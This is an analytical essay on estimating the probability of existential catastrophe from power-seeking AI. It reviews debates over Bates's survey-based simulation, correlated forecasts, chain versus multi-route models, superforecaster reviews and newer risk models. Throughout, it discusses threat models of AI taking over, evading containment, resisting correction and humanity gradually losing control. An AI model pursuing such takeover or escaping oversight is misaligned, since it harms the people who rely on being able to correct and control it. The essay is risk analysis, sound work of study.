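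Froolow gave a better example in the comments. You buy a house in a neighbourhood with some faulty wiring, and the estate agent tells you there is a 10% chance of fire each year. Then a builder tells you that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance of fire each year, and all other houses have about a 1% chance. You should first find out who wired your house, because you should rewire it or sell if it was Smith, and you need to do almost nothing if it wasn't.

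To see what that information is worth, suppose a fire would cost $300,000, and rewiring costs $40,000 and cuts the year's risk to 1%. At a 10% risk, rewiring prevents $27,000 of expected losses, which is less than it costs. In a house that Smith wired, it prevents $147,000. An average risk of 10% implies about an 18% chance that Smith did the work, so finding out before you decide is worth about $20,000. If every house had the same 10% risk, finding out who wired yours would be worth nothing, because it wouldn't change your decision.

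In an earlier discussion on LessWrong, David Chapman had similarly pointed out that two situations with the same probability can call for different decisions, and that ordinary decision theory can handle both. The house example does not count against the arithmetic mean, since 10% is still the right figure for anyone who has to insure the house before learning who wired it. If a programme would remove a tenth of the risk of AI catastrophe in every simulated case, its expected benefit is about 0.97 percentage points. A funder who used 1.6% would estimate the benefit at 0.16 percentage points and undervalue the programme by a factor of six.

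Rheingans-Yoo replied that splitting a probability into a distribution adds nothing by itself, because it can be split in many ways. Suppose you have a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. There could be two equally likely urns, in which 9.9% and 10.1% of the balls are dangerous, or a 10% chance of getting an urn in which 99.1% are dangerous and a 90% chance of getting one in which 0.1% are. With the second pair, removing a few balls after the urn has been chosen would do little, since the outcome is almost settled, but influencing which urn is chosen could remove nearly all the danger.

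Rheingans-Yoo argued that a split is useful for judging an intervention only if it depends on things the intervention cannot change. The wiring example meets this condition, because the owner cannot now change who did the work. It is much less clear whether the survey does. He imagined a quarter of experts saying there is almost no chance that aligned AI is much harder to build, and three quarters saying it is almost certain. They might disagree about a fixed technical fact, or about whether AGI will be available to everyone or only to well-resourced developers with alignment teams, which policy could affect. In the second case, a large share of low-risk cases would not show that safety work has little value, since that work might be what makes those cases more likely.

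The survey also asked for single numbers, so it didn't capture how uncertain each person was. One commenter compared two people who would both answer 50% when asked for the chance of surviving AI. One is sure survival depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Research into the difficulty of alignment could change the second person's estimate a lot but would hardly affect the first person's.

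The spread in Bates's chart therefore measures disagreement between people. If all 42 respondents had answered 80% to every question, the simulation would have given 26% every time, however unsure each of them was, and would have shown no low-risk worlds and nothing worth investigating. Bates didn't let respondents give a range because he planned to build the distributions from the spread of their answers. To find out how much a funder could learn from research, he would have needed to ask each respondent for a range and for the evidence that would narrow it.

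## Whether the steps are independent, and whether they are the right steps

The 9.7% figure comes from mixing different people's answers to the six questions, such as one person's answer about alignment with another's about containment. If people who gave low answers to one question tended to give low answers to the others, this mixing changes the average.

### Aida and Bjorn

A commenter on the essay imagined two forecasters whom we trust equally. Aida gives each of the six steps a probability of 10%, so her overall estimate of the risk is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is about 94%.

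| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Aida and Bjorn, each person's answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Aida and Bjorn, answers mixed | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Bates's survey, each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Bates's survey, answers mixed | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Bates's method picks Aida's or Bjorn's answer separately for each of the six steps, so only one mix in 64 takes all six answers from Bjorn. One answer from Aida cuts the risk to under 10%, and two cut it to under 1%. As a result, the risk is below 3% in 89% of the mixes, although we started with an even chance that Bjorn was right and the risk was 94%.

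For two steps with probabilities a and b, the general rule is:

mean of a × b = (mean of a) × (mean of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when high answers to one question tend to go with high answers to the other. Aida and Bjorn's average for each step is 54.5%, and 54.5% × 54.5% is 29.7%. Their covariance adds another 19.8 percentage points, which gives 49.5%, the true average of 1% and 98%. Random mixing loses those 19.8 points because it sets the covariance to zero, and the loss grows with each further step.

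Each step's probability is also supposed to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If the first step happens, we should trust Bjorn about ten times as much as Aida, because he expected it and she didn't. That makes the second step about 91% likely, and the third about 98%. Multiplying all six probabilities calculated this way gives 47% again. The mixed calculation uses 54.5% for every step, without adjusting for what we learned about who was right.

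Another commenter pointed out that mixing can still be reasonable if the correlation comes from bad reasoning, as Sandberg had argued in the Fermi case. But if the correlation reflects how the world works, mixing loses information. As an example of such a correlation, Bates had seen people suggest that if AI turns out more revolutionary than expected, companies will have more reason to deploy it, it will get more access to powerful resources, and people will find it harder to stop.

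At a commenter's request, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together. The arithmetic mean of the products was 17.3%, above the Future Fund's 15%. Some respondents had skipped questions, which may explain part of the gap between 17.3% and 9.65%. If the rest reflects real links between the steps, the survey is no reason to lower the fund's estimate.

Bates thought correlation might be lowering his result by about half, and that an error of this size mattered little when the uncertainty spanned a factor of ten. That position is easier to defend for the geometric mean of odds, which rises only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Mixing changes this mean only a little, for the same reason that merging steps did, so most of the effect does not show up in Bates's preferred average.

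### How correlated the answers were

Froolow called this the strongest argument against his method. He replied with a table of correlations between the survey questions, which showed more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment question. His results had held when he merged some of the steps, so he thought they would also hold despite these correlations. The commenter who had invented Aida and Bjorn found the correlations smaller than expected and was partly reassured.

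A different commenter objected that the table should have used logarithms, because the answers get multiplied. The difference between 1% and 10% hardly affects an ordinary correlation, but it changes the product tenfold. This is right about the spread of the simulated cases, and so about how many of them are low-risk. (For the arithmetic mean, the ordinary covariance is what counts.)

Bates responded by counting how many probabilities below 10% each of the 42 respondents gave. Five gave exactly one, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. He accepted that this showed some general optimism, but did not think it was enough to change his conclusion.

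The count of very low answers weakens Bates's case more than he suggested. Five people gave 14 of the 19. If the 19 had been scattered at random, we would expect about 0.3 people to have given three or more, but three people did. Mixing answers from different respondents then spreads the low ones across more cases. Only 24% of respondents gave any answer below 10%, but at least 37% of random mixes contain one. Only about 51% of Bates's cases are low-risk, so even a small error of this kind could remove that majority.

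In October 2023, Jaime Sevilla commented on Schukraft's prize announcement that the core problem was assuming the stages were independent. Ted Sanders, who had started that discussion by criticizing the geometric mean, edited his comment to agree. He regretted that the argument about averages had taken so much of the attention.

### Dropping the extreme answers

A few extreme respondents can also have more influence in this simulation than in an ordinary survey. Someone who gives extreme answers to three questions would normally affect one forecast out of 42. Once the simulation mixes answers from different respondents, those three answers can turn up in about three synthetic estimates out of 42. The commenter who raised this noted that Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, dropped the highest and lowest of its seven forecasts at each step when it estimated the risk of nuclear war.

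Bates tried something similar, removing the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Low-risk cases were still common, but cases with a tiny risk were much rarer. Only the containment question still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more. He called this an important limitation that he had overlooked.

He also doubted that anyone knows the other five probabilities that well. In trials of cancer drugs, he said, the best estimate may be that a drug is 50% better than its rivals, while the data still allow for its being no better. It would be odd to know more about AI than about a drug that has been through a trial. That is a fair reason to keep the ranges wide, but it doesn't show that the survey's lowest answers should set the low end. In the Fermi paper, ignorance about chemistry justified the long tail. In "Dissolving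 AI Risk", the tail comes from the answers of about four people per question, and the headline figure more than quadruples when those answers and the four highest are removed.

### One chain or several routes

Correlation affects how to combine the six numbers. Several critics thought that six steps in a row were the wrong model to begin with.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, made this objection when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. In his view, catastrophe is the default outcome, and humanity survives only if several things go right. He expected governments and companies to respond badly even to clear warnings, and put the risk above 77%.

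Reversing the model also reverses Bates's result. Suppose survival needs six things to go right, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 100%. The average chance of survival is 4.7%, and in about two thirds of cases it is below 3%. Running this model through the same simulation would suggest that we probably live in a world where catastrophe is almost certain, even though the uncertainty about each step is the same as in the earlier example, where most worlds were safe. One commenter on the essay predicted this result for disjunctive models, and thought the overestimate would be just as bad as Bates's underestimate.

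Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, thought the six steps encourage people to ask whether some particular AI will take over. He thought they should instead ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such an AI, which may be hard when many companies and governments can build one. His own probabilities for the steps multiplied to 30%, and he guessed 35% to 40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Carlsmith replied that asking how the world reaches a good outcome would bring in too much, including misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that unrelated disasters were outside the project, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent a takeover.

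The total risk depends heavily on how many AGIs people build. A world with a 3% risk from each AGI is at Bates's threshold for low risk, but if people build ten AGIs and the risks are independent, the total is about 26%.

Another commenter reviewed each step and thought some were unnecessary. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, much as some biologists do risky research on viruses. Even if alignment is easy, someone may try a different method to see what happens.

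Carlsmith had warned that multiplying stages can bias the answer, but he also pointed out, in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true at once.

Froolow's main reply was that the critics should publish a model with numbers. He didn't find the labels "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" useful, since a good model multiplies or adds as the world requires. He also argued that even a branching model would contain some chains, where low answers would have the same effect. His shortened, four-step version had kept the lopsided pattern.

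The request for numbers was reasonable, but testing a shorter chain doesn't answer the objection, because it still models the risk as a chain of steps. The lack of a rival model also doesn't show that the published one is correct. A commenter suggested running the simulation on several models and weighting the results by how plausible each model is. Even a model with a small weight can change the result a lot. If we give 90% of the weight to Bates's arithmetic mean of 9.65% and 10% to a model in which the risk is 80%, the combined risk is 16.7%.

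### A race against alignment

Bates examined model structure himself in a second essay, written for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. He had hoped the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project would do this work, but he believed the collapse of FTX had stopped it by then. He argued that people working on AI risk spend too much effort refining probabilities and too little questioning the models that use them.

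Froolow chose to test one assumption in Carlsmith's model. The model estimates the probability that every step towards an AI catastrophe occurs, without accounting for what else might happen first. Froolow compared the real situation to a race between a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, and a solution to alignment. If either of the last two comes first, AI can no longer cause the catastrophe he was estimating.

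Froolow fixed the probability of each step at an average from his 2022 survey, so that his earlier sampling method could not affect the result. He then drew dates for catastrophe and alignment at random from the respondents' answers and simulated thousands of times which came first. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and alignment in 2060, so in a model using only the medians, alignment would come just too late. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment to come first. Once the model allowed for this spread, the estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

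In the model, moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points for each year of delay. Bates wasn't confident that his model was good enough to support that figure.

The model treats alignment as a single event that removes all the risk, and assumes that time limits progress, when money or expertise might. Some of the probability removed from AI catastrophe also moves to other disasters, such as nuclear war, so humanity's chance of survival improves by less than the headline result suggests. Bates acknowledged these problems, but there may be two more. Respondents who expected alignment to arrive in time may have already lowered their estimates of catastrophe, in which case the model counts that expectation twice. Drawing each date separately can also pair one person's date for alignment with another's date for catastrophe,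 which repeats the mixing problem.

The essay supports his general point, since one change to the structure cut the estimate by almost a third. But that change added another way to escape catastrophe. His critics had mostly proposed more ways for it to happen, and he didn't test those.

### The superforecasters' answers

The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, to review Carlsmith's report. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views and updated their answers. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

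The group was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. It gave 80% to advanced AI becoming feasible by 2070, 90% to strong incentives and 58% to alignment being difficult. It was much more optimistic about the last three. It gave 25% to failures that cause enormous damage (Carlsmith gave 65%), 5% to these growing until humanity is disempowered (Carlsmith gave 40%), and 40% to that being an existential catastrophe (Carlsmith gave 95%).

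These six medians multiply to about 0.2%. The superforecasters' median estimate for all six steps together was 1%, five times as high. The median for each step can come from a different person, so multiplying medians also mixes respondents. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if someone develops AGI by 2070. This estimate should be higher because it covers a longer period and assumes AGI, but it is the closest of the three to the question Bates was trying to answer.

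Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little. He didn't find the written arguments persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to questions about the distant future. He also thought the last step was largely a matter of ethics, so he had less reason to defer to forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from a 2022 tournament with what happened later. On three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while specialists had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more, which counts against relying on them to predict how quickly AI will improve. However, the superforecasters' main disagreement with Carlsmith was about whether people could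 contain a dangerous system, which those tests did not measure.

### Newer models

More recent work has offered alternatives to a single chain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two routes together:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI and p₂ the probability that it takes over. Catastrophe follows if the AI is misaligned (p₃), or if it is aligned but people can't correct it (p₄). With all four probabilities at 50%, the risk is 18.75%. It would be 6.25% if catastrophe required all four steps.

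As Kate Vredenburgh describes, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what could prevent it. They consider four possibilities: technical barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough, humanity bans it, its goals turn out to be safe, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. Starting from destruction therefore doesn't always give a high probability of catastrophe. It does for Soares because he thinks several things must all go right to avoid it.

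If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, the risk in this model is 6.25%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argued that this calculation overstates how independent the safeguards are. People would probably use AI to supervise AI, which works only if the supervising AI is aligned. If half of the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment, then once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of working. The risk then rises to 9.4%, or to 10.4% if some methods also depend on a ban.

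Grossi then showed that a total means little when the list of safeguards may be incomplete. Adding one unknown safeguard with a 50% chance of success halves the original 6.25% risk, and adding four reduces it to 0.39%. The 50% figures represent ignorance, so these results are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show that the choice of steps can change the estimate as much as Bates's sampling did.

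In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal formula that multiplies the same factors for every danger. They describe a route on which people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take back control. This route need not involve an acute disaster, so it could bypass Carlsmith's fourth step, the trillion dollars of damage. They give no overall probability.

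Other researchers have carried ranges through several steps, as Bates wanted, mostly for smaller and more measurable harms. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each part of a scenario, then run simulations to get a distribution of the total risk. This captures each expert's uncertainty, which Bates's survey could not do. Murray and colleagues warn that simple ways of combining probabilities often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence, and describe how Bayesian networks can represent the links between events by letting the probability of one depend on others.

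The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The range of possible damage generally widened as AI became more capable, and no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty. If the same held for loss of control, it would be harder to carry out Bates's plan to find the one or two questions that separate safe worlds from dangerous ones.

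The commenter who proposed Aida and Bjorn guessed that a copula might solve the problem. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions and controls how strongly high values of one go with high values of another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas among the standard tools for linked risks. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses them with Markov chains, in which each stage depends on the one before, and works through an example about warehouse robots. So Bates could have kept the simulation and dropped the assumption of independence. He would still have needed evidence of how strongly the steps are linked, and 42 sets of answers provide only a little.

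Surveys that ask directly for the total risk avoid the mixing problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes answers from 1,321 AI researchers. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. These answers have the lopsided shape that Bates described, without anyone multiplying steps. But most of these researchers put the risk at 3% or higher.

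### What AI agents change

The incentive to build AI systems that make plans and carry out long tasks, one of the six steps, is much less uncertain than it was in 2022. Companies now sell such systems, so there is little doubt that the incentive exists. This has a small effect on the overall probability, because forecasters already gave this step a high probability. Raising the superforecasters' 90% to 100% increases their product by about 11%, and raising the 97.2% in Bates's survey to 100% increases his by about 3%.

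It also does little to show whose other answers to trust. If Aida and Bjorn saw their first step come true, the estimate that keeps each person's answers together would jump from 47% to 86%, because Aida had thought that step unlikely. In the survey, though, hardly anyone doubted the incentives, so optimists and pessimists both predicted this correctly. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest of a pathway, and the wide use of agents leaves open whether people could contain one that tried to take control.
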